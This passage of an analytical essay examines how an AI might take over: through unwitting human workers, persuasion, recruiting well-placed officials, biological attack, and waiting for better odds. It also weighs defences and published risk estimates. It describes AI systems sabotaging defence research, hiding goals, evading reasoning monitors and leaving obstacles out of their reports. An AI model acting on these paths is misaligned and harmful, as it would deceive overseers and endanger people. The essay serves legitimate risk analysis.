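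Human employers have hidden the purpose of their work from much larger workforces. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak in 1944, and most of them did not know what they were making. But the project had government money, armed guards and wartime censorship, and Soviet spies still infiltrated it.

Unwitting help is the most plausible kind, but running errands is much simpler than running a power station. AI depends on the work of tens of millions of people, who already have employers, so an AI would not have to recruit them. It would only have to avoid giving them a reason to stop working, and they would not need to take any other part in a takeover.

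### One conversation with an AI

AI is now better than skilled humans at persuasion, at least in writing, which could help it win over people who would otherwise object. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. Participants in the other groups exchanged messages with either an AI or a human persuader, and the researchers did not tell them which.

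In three of the experiments, the persuaders argued for a position on one of ten British policy questions, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Some human persuaders were ordinary members of the public, and others had won a four-round online persuasion tournament or competed at world debating championships. There were also 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The experts could prepare and compete for bonuses of £1,000.

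The AI systems moved opinion about 14 points more than the neutral chat did, 6.0 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. Some of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and reviewed their own results, which reduced the AI's lead to 4.1 points.

The fourth experiment used real money. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children competed with an AI to raise money for the same cause. After the conversation, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

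In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. They asked about opinions five to ten months after the conversations and offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the fundraising.

| Measure | Straight after the conversation | Months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on opinion | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders' effect on opinion | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, too small to detect |
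| AI's lead over canvassers in gifts | 14.7 pence | 1.4 pence, too small to detect |

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) also found that leading models persuade well. They tested seven models on 19,145 people, and the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

These results make it more believable that an AI could influence people who choose to talk with it at length, as the politicians do in *AI 2027*. They don't show that it could talk anyone into anything, because an average shift of 14 points on a 100-point scale leaves many people on the side where they started.

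### Eight weeks of covert argument

All of those participants had agreed to a conversation in which somebody tried to change their minds. An AI trying to influence a whole country without revealing its purpose would have to do so during ordinary conversations about things like recipes and spreadsheets. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something close to that in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

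Researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

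The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a fuller three-question scale, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 points in the right one.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw the message, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But among people who did see it, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

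People in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. An AI that argued harder would probably have had more effect but been easier to detect.

The experiment may overstate or understate what a hostile AI could do. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and they expect smaller effects on a more divisive one. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions and told it to be restrained, whereas a developer could train a model to persuade. People might also trust an assistant they had used for years more than one they had used for a month.

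This is fairly strong evidence against scenarios in which an AI quietly wins over a whole population through everyday chat. It is weaker evidence about leaders, because a minister who asks an AI adviser every day what to do about AI has already raised the subject and expects an opinion. Those exchanges are more like the open conversation, but none of these experiments tested such conversations repeated for months with someone who has real power.

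### From opinion to power

Giving away part of a £1 bonus is easy, but betraying an employer can end a person's career or send them to prison for years, and surrendering a country's independence may be impossible to undo. The participants in the fundraising experiment also had no reason to think that Save the Children meant them harm.

An AI's ability to change opinions may not predict its ability to change behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI systems ask people in Britain to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a short conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who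 already sympathised with the cause.

An AI attempting a takeover might get people to act on views they already hold, such as wanting cheaper services or a stronger army, without changing anyone's mind. But it would have far fewer people to mobilise for a cause that almost nobody supports, such as putting a machine permanently in charge.

Another obstacle is that AI's effect on opinion fades. If the effect fell by a constant percentage each month, from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months, it halved roughly every three and a half months. An AI that needed public support for years would have to keep renewing it, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would add to the effect or become less persuasive. Fading matters less when a decision is hard to reverse. If the public approves an automated army and regrets it nine months later, the army may already exist.

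In most of these experiments, people also heard only one side. In real politics, opponents reply, journalists investigate, and families argue. If both sides had equally persuasive AI systems, much of the advantage might cancel out, but that depends on who supplies the systems. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies behind the most persuasive systems could skew public debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A misaligned model that people on every side relied on could do the same.

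Felix Simon, who studies AI and the news, thinks the common fear of AI swinging elections is misplaced. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, he writes that this scenario "isn't even close", and worries more about a slow loss of trust in institutions. Some evidence points the same way. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI tried in conversation to either strengthen or weaken people's political views. It made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that it could make them more confident.

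If that result holds more widely, AI would be better at making people doubtful than at making them committed to a cause. It would then struggle to create committed allies, but bystanders don't need to be committed to anything. People who no longer know whom to believe may be slow to organise against a threat, though they may also be slow to hand over power. The study covered issues such as housing and immigration, where people had no emergency to respond to, so its results may not apply in one.

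### A few people in the right posts

An AI might not need the public's help. In Karnofsky's account, it might gain the cooperation of key people, such as political leaders or the heads of companies that run large numbers of AI systems. Average effects on survey participants are weak evidence of whether it could do so, because an AI that needed only one ally could succeed even if it failed to win over nearly everyone else.

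It would still have to avoid exposure. Suppose an AI approached 50 officials, and each had a 2% chance of agreeing and a 20% chance of reporting the approach. The chance that at least one agreed would be

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

but the chance that nobody reported it would be 0.8^50, or about one in 70,000. The figures are invented, and officials might often fail to recognise what they were reporting. They show why a low success rate is a bigger problem for a conspirator than for a charity.

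Espionage provides the best evidence that well-placed people sometimes change sides. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling the names of the agency's Soviet sources to Moscow in 1985. He received about $2.5 million, and the CIA took nine years to catch him. His case shows that some people in sensitive posts will betray their side for money. But Ames volunteered, so it doesn't show that a persuader can win over whichever person it needs.

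There is also a small precedent for loyalty to an AI. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He invited a lawyer to represent it and took his case to the press, and Google fired him. Lemoine acted openly and gave the chatbot no power, but he risked his career for a program much weaker than today's chatbots.

Even holding the right posts may not be enough to take power if subordinates refuse to obey. In August 1991 the Soviet Union's vice-president, prime minister, defence minister, interior minister and head of the KGB attempted a coup together. It failed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

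Automation would remove this safeguard. As the essay *Liberty by Design* points out, a fully automated institution has nobody left to refuse an illegal order or expose it. An AI would therefore need fewer allies as governments automated their offices and armies. The plotters of 1991 needed thousands of soldiers to obey them, but with an automated army they might have needed only the few people who could give it orders.

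## Whether defences would stop a biological attack

Writers who drop nanotechnology but still need something that acts quickly on the whole world tend to turn to biology, as all three of the detailed stories from 2025 do. Germs already copy themselves, which is the ability that made nanotechnology so powerful in Yudkowsky's scenario. A contagious disease can therefore spread without an army that keeps obeying the AI or robots that somebody has to build first.

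RAND's team could not determine whether a designed disease might kill everyone, because that depended on how many people never caught it. Better defences would raise that number. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) complains that the scenario hardly allows for better defences. He argues that a world able to build such weapons could also build much stronger protection than people have now.

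### How developers rate current models

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, the company decided in July 2025 to treat ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI gave the same rating to its latest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. Mowshowitz doubts that the model belongs at Critical, the level above High, but isn't certain.

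Anthropic judged that month that its Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the second of its thresholds for biological risk. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the decision but wants Anthropic to say what result would have crossed the threshold. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, similarly reported mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step change in biological capability (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

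These ratings cover what a model can do or help people do, but not whether an AI could carry out an attack by itself or whether the attack would get past a country's defences. The levels are also so broad that OpenAI's rating stayed the same for 16 months while its models improved a great deal.

### Better tools for both sides

Buterin accepts most of the world that *AI 2027* describes and asks what else would be true in it. He doesn't argue about when superintelligence will arrive or whether it would be hostile. In that world, medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029, and the leading AI is covering fields with factories and solar panels by 2030. Yet people seem to have roughly the protection against disease that they have today. Buterin writes that if the strongest AI can do all that, the second-strongest should be able to put some sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

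He has three kinds of defence in mind, all of which people are already developing:

- cleaner indoor air, from ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps
- tests that run in the background, telling people within hours that they are infected and picking up unfamiliar viruses in the environment
- ways of strengthening the immune system that are safer, more general and easier to make locally than the Covid-19 vaccines

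He guesses that cleaner air would cut transmission fourfold and early warning threefold, because infected people would know at once to stay at home. Even a crude boost to immunity might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Suppose that each person with a disease would otherwise infect 15 others, which is about as contagious as any known airborne disease. With all three defences in place, the number would be

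15 ÷ (4 × 3 × 1.5) = 15 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.83

An outbreak shrinks whenever this number is below one. At 0.83, a single case would lead to about five more before the disease died out.

### When only some people have the defences

The calculation assumes that everyone has all three defences. If a defence that cuts transmission by a factor of k covers only a share c of it, the fraction of transmission that remains is

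(1 − c) + c/k

If half of transmission is covered, for example, cleaner air leaves 62.5% of it (0.5 + 0.5/4) instead of 25%. The table shows the results of multiplying the remaining fractions for the three defences, again for a disease that each case would otherwise pass to 15 people.

| Share covered by each defence | Total cut in transmission | People each case infects | New cases in the fifth round, starting from one |
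|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 15 | about 760,000 |
| 50% | 2.9-fold | 5.2 | about 3,800 |
| 80% | 7.3-fold | 2.1 | about 37 |
| 90% | 11-fold | 1.4 | about 5 |
| 95% | 14-fold | 1.1 | 1 or 2 |
| 100% | 18-fold | 0.83 | fewer than 1 |

Half the coverage therefore provides much less than half the protection. Coverage has to reach about 97% before this disease dies out. A less contagious disease is far easier to stop. If each case would otherwise infect three people, coverage of a little over half is enough. Even where partial coverage fails to stop the spread, it delays it a lot, and doctors could use that time to make vaccines and treatments.

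The real threshold could be higher or lower than 97%, because Buterin's factors are rough guesses. He puts the combined effect at 10- to 20-fold, "if not more". At 10-fold, each case would still infect 1.5 people even if everyone had the defences. The defences would probably also overlap, which would make their combined effect smaller than multiplying the factors suggests. Someone who stays at home after a warning can no longer infect people at the office, so the office's filters prevent fewer infections. But Buterin thinks all three defences could become much better than his figures assume.

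The averages also hide differences between places. A town with none of the defences would have an outbreak as bad as before, however well the rest of the country had protected itself. Something similar happened in London, which built its main sewers only after decades of cholera epidemics. When cholera returned in 1866, it killed more than 5,000 people in the East End, where the new sewers were not yet finished.

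### What Buterin leaves out

Buterin says his biological arguments do not cover mirror life or the mosquito-sized drones that *AI 2027* expects from 2029. He thinks neither could produce a sudden, complete victory, and that it is easier to see how people would defend themselves against them, but he doesn't work out how. Leaving out mirror life is a large exception, because it is the plague in Clymer's story. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says an AI far stronger than today's might discover how to make mirror life much sooner than the decade or more that scientists expected in 2024.

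Buterin says a biological war would be extremely dangerous whatever people do. He hopes that a high chance of an attack failing even partially would deter an AI that is already powerful and has a lot to lose.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay with comments and accepted part of this. He suspects that real events would be messier than his scenario, which he and his colleagues kept simple partly to save space. He thinks good defences might well prevent a single decisive strike but would not stop the AI from winning the war that followed. By then it would command a huge force of robots and drones built in the world's two largest economies. Deterrence would therefore do more to prevent extinction than to prevent a takeover.

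### Whether anyone would build them beforehand

In a reply written before he read the essay, Yudkowsky challenged the expectation that defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI. Some people have developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots, and he asked where he could find the AI that talks them out of these delusions, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even the Covid-19 pandemic did not lead to massive investment in defences that would be ready before the next pandemic.

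The chatbot example is weak, since few people had foreseen the problem, but the pandemic example is stronger because governments have known about pandemics for a long time. If a disaster that killed millions did not persuade them to clean the air in public buildings, a warning about AI may not either. Buterin acknowledges in his essay that some of his measures may be technically feasible but unrealistic to put in place soon.

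Amodei favours research on air purification and early detection, but he expects only limited help from biological defences, because germs spread by themselves while people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people very quickly. This is a good argument about defences that start after an outbreak begins. It applies much less to air filters installed beforehand, which work without anyone having to notice the disease. Cleaner air therefore matters more to Buterin's case than faster vaccines, but it requires work on nearly every building.

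Improving ventilation could be slow. If owners replaced their systems only when they wore out, say every 20 years, about 15% of buildings would have better air after three years. By itself, that would lower the number of people each case infects from 15 to 13.3. Robots might do the work much faster in the world of *AI 2027*, but someone would still have to order it. Cleaner air would also reduce colds and flu, so some owners might pay for it without thinking about an attack.

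### Protecting everyone or stopping attackers

Buterin prefers defences that "armor the sheep", such as filters, to ones that "hunt down all the wolves", such as surveillance. A filter is much less useful than a surveillance system to whoever seizes it. Surveillance good enough to find every possible attacker concentrates a great deal of power, and he worries that a powerful AI could take over the system and use it against people.

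Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better where people have the choice, but thinks they often don't. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour would not be feasible. He would decide case by case, and thinks armour is not enough against superintelligence. There, he thinks the best strategy is to make sure that the most powerful AIs at any time are trustworthy, though it may be acceptable for weaker ones to have bad goals.

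The two positions are partly compatible, since a government can pay for ventilation and also inspect AI companies. They differ over what happens if inspection fails and the most powerful AI turns out to be hostile. Buterin wants protection that would still work then, and Kokotajlo doubts that much of it would.

### When the attacker designs the defences

Kokotajlo's main doubt is about who would develop the new medicines and sensors. He thinks a world could cure ageing and still have weak defences, because he imagines the leading AI companies buying, joining or crushing their rivals during 2028. After that, nearly all new technology would come from AI systems working together towards their own goals. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, made the same point in the discussion under the post. If one defence would block a takeover, those AI systems could fail to produce it or produce a poor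 version.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thought it would be risky for the AI to withhold good ideas for defences. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, the company would have some evidence of sabotage and could train the AI not to hold back. That training might even remove the AI's bad goals.

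Kokotajlo answered by comparing the AI to OpenAI. Many people would like the company to do more to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and outside experts could list ten good ways to do it. He expects that OpenAI is doing none of them, yet there is no consensus that this proves bad intentions. An AI could likewise run many impressive defence projects and neglect only the ones that mattered. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, replied that strong pressure from the government and most of society would change what OpenAI does, and that a company has at least that much power over its own AI. Kokotajlo conceded that the situation would be different if a company's whole staff distrusted its AI. He had been imagining a few worried junior employees and leaders who trusted the AI.

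Davidson's test seems worth running, but it works only while human experts can still recognise a good defence that the AI has left out. Developers can't assume that current models report their research honestly. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both behaviours would make sabotage of research on defences harder to notice, though neither result shows that the model sabotages it.

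### How many independent AIs, and how far behind

Buterin agrees that defence is unrealistic if one AI gets far ahead of all others. For defence to succeed, he says, local authorities must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control them all. That AI must also be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to bother with defence.

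He is optimistic about the second condition because he expects software developers to use AI to find every serious flaw before release. *AI 2027* describes 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If those copies can't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, he argues, superintelligence is much weaker than the scenario assumes. For the third condition, he wants people to have their own AI that checks what more persuasive systems tell them. Politicians and officials would need it most. Kokotajlo objects that in his scenario nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so no such checker exists.

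A rival AI would also have to be close behind the leader. Kokotajlo thinks six months behind is probably too far. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of one another, though he expects making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than that. Davidson thinks six months would be close enough, since building factories and taking over would take years.

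The value of a six-month lead depends on how fast AI is improving. In a 2024 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Buterin pointed out that steady exponential growth preserves the ratio between a leader and its rivals, while faster growth widens it. If capability doubled every six months, an AI six months ahead would be twice as capable as its rival. If it doubled every month, the same lead would make it 64 times as capable.

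Several AIs might also side with one another against people. Finnveden thinks this is likely if they all have bad goals. Davidson asks why none of them would make a deal with people instead and expose the rest. People can use courts and contracts to make their promises believable, whereas an AI planning to break the law and seize power is hard to trust. Finnveden likes the idea of offering deals but doubts that people would offer enough. He also thinks people would probably become unable to judge which AI was telling the truth about the others.

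Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write a rival version of *AI 2027* in which the defences work. He predicted that the plot would stall in 2028, the first year anyone could build trustworthy AI advisers, because the leading AI might already be undermining whoever tried. Both accept that slower progress would help. Fast progress weakens defence by leaving less time to refit buildings and making any lead a bigger advantage. Extra AI companies would make up for this only if at least one had an AI that was really on people's side, and people installed the defences it designed before they needed them.

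## What removing new technology does to estimates of probability and timing

Air filters, manual switches and AI's dependence on human workers all make a takeover harder, though nobody can say by how much. People have still estimated the overall danger, and the published figures range from a small fraction of 1% to nearly 100%. Much of the spread is real disagreement, but some comes from people answering different questions. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains, "doom" means extinction to some forecasters, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. The forecasts' deadlines also vary, from next year to 2100.

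### An estimate in six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) is one of the best-known attempts to estimate the risk by breaking it into parts. Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best people at something that brings power, such as hacking, persuasion or research, and that make plans and understand how power would help with them. He lists six conditions for a catastrophe by 2070 and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold.

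| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power against people's wishes and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
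| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good the future can be | 95% |

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%

Leaving out the last condition gives an implied 5.4% chance of a takeover. Carlsmith published these figures in 2021, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate of catastrophe to more than 10%.

The AI's tools matter most in the step from a trillion dollars of damage to a permanent loss of human power. Carlsmith discusses eleven factors that could affect this step. Most involve ordinary means, such as hacking, money, hired labour and social influence. One is developing new technology, which he warns could take laboratories, workers and a lot of time. He doesn't say how much of his 40% estimate for this step depends on new technology.

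Readers can supply their own estimate of how much of the 40% would remain without new technology. If three-quarters remains, the probability of that step falls to 30% and the overall estimate falls from 5.1% to 3.9%. If only a quarter remains, the overall estimate falls to 1.3%.

### Tournaments and expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. Its 169 participants were experts and "superforecasters", people with good records of predicting events, mostly in politics and economics over short periods. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The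 tournament counted any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive as extinction.

Doubts about whether powerful AI would arrive explain only part of the low figures. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that human-level AI had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Most of these superforecasters still thought extinction very unlikely. Some participants argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult logistically and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill people in remote places.

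Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that the tournament's superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 9.3% chance to the result that AI achieved on a test of competition mathematics, and experts had given it 21.4%. Across all 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, however, the two groups did about equally well, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The superforecasters' underestimate of AI progress is a reason to distrust their dates, but it's much weaker evidence about whether a capable AI could kill everyone.

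More discussion may not bring the two sides together. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them discuss the question. The concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%.

The most recent large survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from May and June 2026. The institute asked a panel how likely AI was to directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. It asked separately about slow progress, where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, where AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by then. The median expert's estimate for 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. For 2030,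 the estimates were 0.08% and 1%.

### What prominent researchers have said

Individuals' estimates are usually higher and less precise. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has given figures of 10–20%, but told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is making a wild guess. In a discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20% and called his figures gut feelings. Axios also lists Dario Amodei at 10–25% for a catastrophic outcome, Elon Musk at around 20% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

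In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The Center for AI Safety reported the figure in its newsletter, *AISN #81*, along with his view that current models pose little risk.

Paul Christiano's statements in November 2026 are more useful here because he said what he meant by a takeover. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". In the takeover he described, AI systems would be in charge, and even the American president would have no more chance of stopping them than an ordinary citizen has of stopping the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require it. He said the three-year risk is "something like a coin flip" if development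 continues as fast as possible.

A week later, in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He thought it would be significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, these figures imply that he sees a more than 30% chance that superintelligence arriving within the year would be followed by a takeover in the same year.

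Christiano had earlier put the overall chance of an AI takeover at 22%, according to Longterm Wiki. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports that Christiano's recent change of view came partly from hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month, and partly from METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic had sped up. That evidence is about how soon AI will be very capable, not about a new weapon or a new kind of machine.

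| Who made the estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe | 2070 | About 5%, later more than 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 12% |
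| Expert panel, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Hinton | Catastrophic harm | 20 years | 20% |
| Amodei | Catastrophic outcome | None given | 10–25% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | 10 years | More than 10% |
| Christiano, 2026 | Takeover | 1 year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano, 2026 | Takeover | 3 years | About 50% at full speed |

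### No estimate separates the technologies

None of these figures is conditional on the technology available to the AI, and nobody appears to have published one that is. The tournament could easily have produced one, since its participants discussed mechanisms, but the teams that thought extinction plausible gave a single probability covering nanobots, biological weapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains. The 2026 panel's forecasts are conditional on the pace of AI progress, which doesn't separate existing technology from new technology, because fast progress could make both hacking and invention easier.

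*AI Doom Markets* describes a market on Manifold, a site where people bet on predictions, about how AI would kill everyone if it did. When the post appeared, the leading answer was that AI would gradually monopolise resources, and an engineered pandemic was second. The prices are weak evidence of how likely each answer is, because no bettor would survive to collect the winnings.

Even a perfect forecast of which technology an AI would use to take over wouldn't tell us how likely a takeover would be without that technology. If burglars enter a house through the window 80% of the time, barring the window won't prevent 80% of burglaries when the door is unlocked, because burglars can use the door instead. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks an AI would probably choose nanotechnology may also think it would succeed almost as often without it.

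Suppose a survey asked for the chance of an AI takeover by 2060 if nobody has built molecular machines by then. Forecasters might reasonably lower their estimates because the absence of such machines suggests that AI had progressed slowly. To find out how much the machines themselves affect the risk, the survey would have to ask forecasters to assume that such machines are chemically impossible and that AI progresses just as they already expect.

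### Splitting the probability

Without published figures, the effect of removing new technology has to come from a formula:

P(takeover) = P(ordinary means suffice) + P(only new technology suffices)

Both terms include the chance that an AI tries. If either kind of tool would have been enough, the case belongs under ordinary means, to avoid double counting. Without new technology, the last term disappears and the other stays the same, provided the AI is just as likely to try.

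Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that an AI attempts a takeover, and that ordinary means and new technology would each succeed in half of all attempts. Ordinary means alone therefore give a 10% chance of takeover (0.20 × 0.5). If the two routes are independent, new technology would also succeed in half of the attempts where ordinary means fail, which adds 5% (0.20 × 0.5 × 0.5). The total chance of takeover is 15% with new technology and 10% without it.

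The routes might instead succeed and fail together. Perhaps both work if people don't notice the AI's preparations, and both fail if they do. Any attempt that would fail without new technology would then also fail with it, so the probability is 10% either way.

The table adds two invented cases in which the routes are independent and new technology still works half the time, but ordinary means are much weaker or much stronger.

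| Case | Ordinary means suffice | Only new technology suffices | Total | Total without new technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each route works half the time, independently | 10% | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Each works half the time, always together | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Ordinary means work in 2% of attempts | 0.4% | 9.8% | 10.2% | 0.4% |
| Ordinary means work in 95% of attempts | 19% | 0.5% | 19.5% | 19% |

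If ordinary means of takeover rarely work, removing new technology cuts the estimate from about 10% to 0.4%. If they nearly always work, the estimate barely changes, and MIRI's view that a superintelligence has many routes to victory is close to this case. Two people who both say 10% may therefore have to change their estimates by very different amounts if nanotechnology proves impossible.

One person may also need different rows for different outcomes. Someone persuaded by RAND's study might think that a direct attack by ordinary means would rarely kill everyone, but that ordinary means would quite often be enough to take power.

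Most people who doubt nanotechnology already give it little weight in their estimates of the risk. In the case where each route independently works half the time, suppose the new technology has only a one in ten chance of being possible at all. It would then add 0.5 percentage points instead of 5, for a total of 10.5%. Learning that it is impossible would remove only that half point. People who were confident the technology would work and doubtful about the other routes should revise their estimates most.

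### An AI that can wait

The calculation so far keeps the chance of an attempt at 20%, but an AI that can judge its odds might not try when they are poor. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and continued cooperation with people at 60. If p is its chance of success, trying is worth 100p, so it should try only if p is above 60%.

If the routes are independent and each works half the time, the chance that at least one works is 75%, so the AI tries. Without new technology, its chance of success is 50%, so it doesn't try. The probability of a takeover then falls from 15% to zero, at least for the time being, rather than to the 10% given by the simple formula. If cooperation were worth 80 to the AI, it wouldn't try in either case, and both probabilities would be zero. If cooperation were worth only 40, it would try in both cases, and the original figures would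 stand.

Carlsmith also argues, without giving numbers, that a less capable system would find it harder to gain and keep power, so it would have a stronger incentive to cooperate and settle for what people give it. He adds that an AI that hides its goals and waits could have a better chance of success if other hostile systems had already disrupted society.

Waiting may thus produce fewer attempts that are each more likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI will attempt a takeover, and an attempt today would have a 50% chance of success. The risk of a takeover is then 10%. If the AI instead waits until people have automated their armies, its chance of success rises to 80%. If people have a one in four chance of discovering and correcting its goals before then, the chance of an attempt falls to 15%, but the risk of a takeover rises to 12%. The delay makes people less safe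 in this example because automating their armies gives the AI weapons it can use. If they had also used the delay to raise their chance of correcting its goals to one in two, the risk would have fallen to 8%.

Some AI systems might attempt a takeover despite poor odds, as titotal expects. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that people would see increasingly severe failures that they could still contain, and that the worst would lead to new laws, product recalls or even bans. But he expects fewer warnings as AI gets better at predicting what people will catch. Developers might also train a system to hide its bad behaviour while believing they had removed it.

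Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that most kinds of impatience make a takeover less likely, because much of what the AI wants may have lost its value by the time it wins. An impatient AI would also be more willing to accept a deal from people. Ordinary means are usually slow, so removing faster tools would discourage impatient AIs more than patient ones.

### From takeover to extinction

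Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, also offers one of the few published estimates of what would follow a takeover. Its notes put the chance of extinction at about 25% and the expected share of living people who would die at about 50%. "Extinction" here means that everyone is dead within 300 years because of the takeover.

Of the 25%, 15 percentage points come from the chance that the AI's industry would make the planet unlivable as a side effect, 4 from AI that actively wants people dead, and about 5 from the violence of the takeover itself. According to the notes, most AI systems would probably have at least a slight reason to keep people alive, perhaps left over from training, and doing so would take very little of their resources. A commenter found this far too hopeful and put the chance that the AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction much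 more likely.

With this ratio, takeover and extinction estimates that look far apart may nearly agree. If a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, Christiano's 50% chance of takeover corresponds to a 12.5% chance of extinction, close to Hubinger's figure of more than 10%. The comparison is loose, because the two estimates have different deadlines and neither man has endorsed Redwood Research's ratio.

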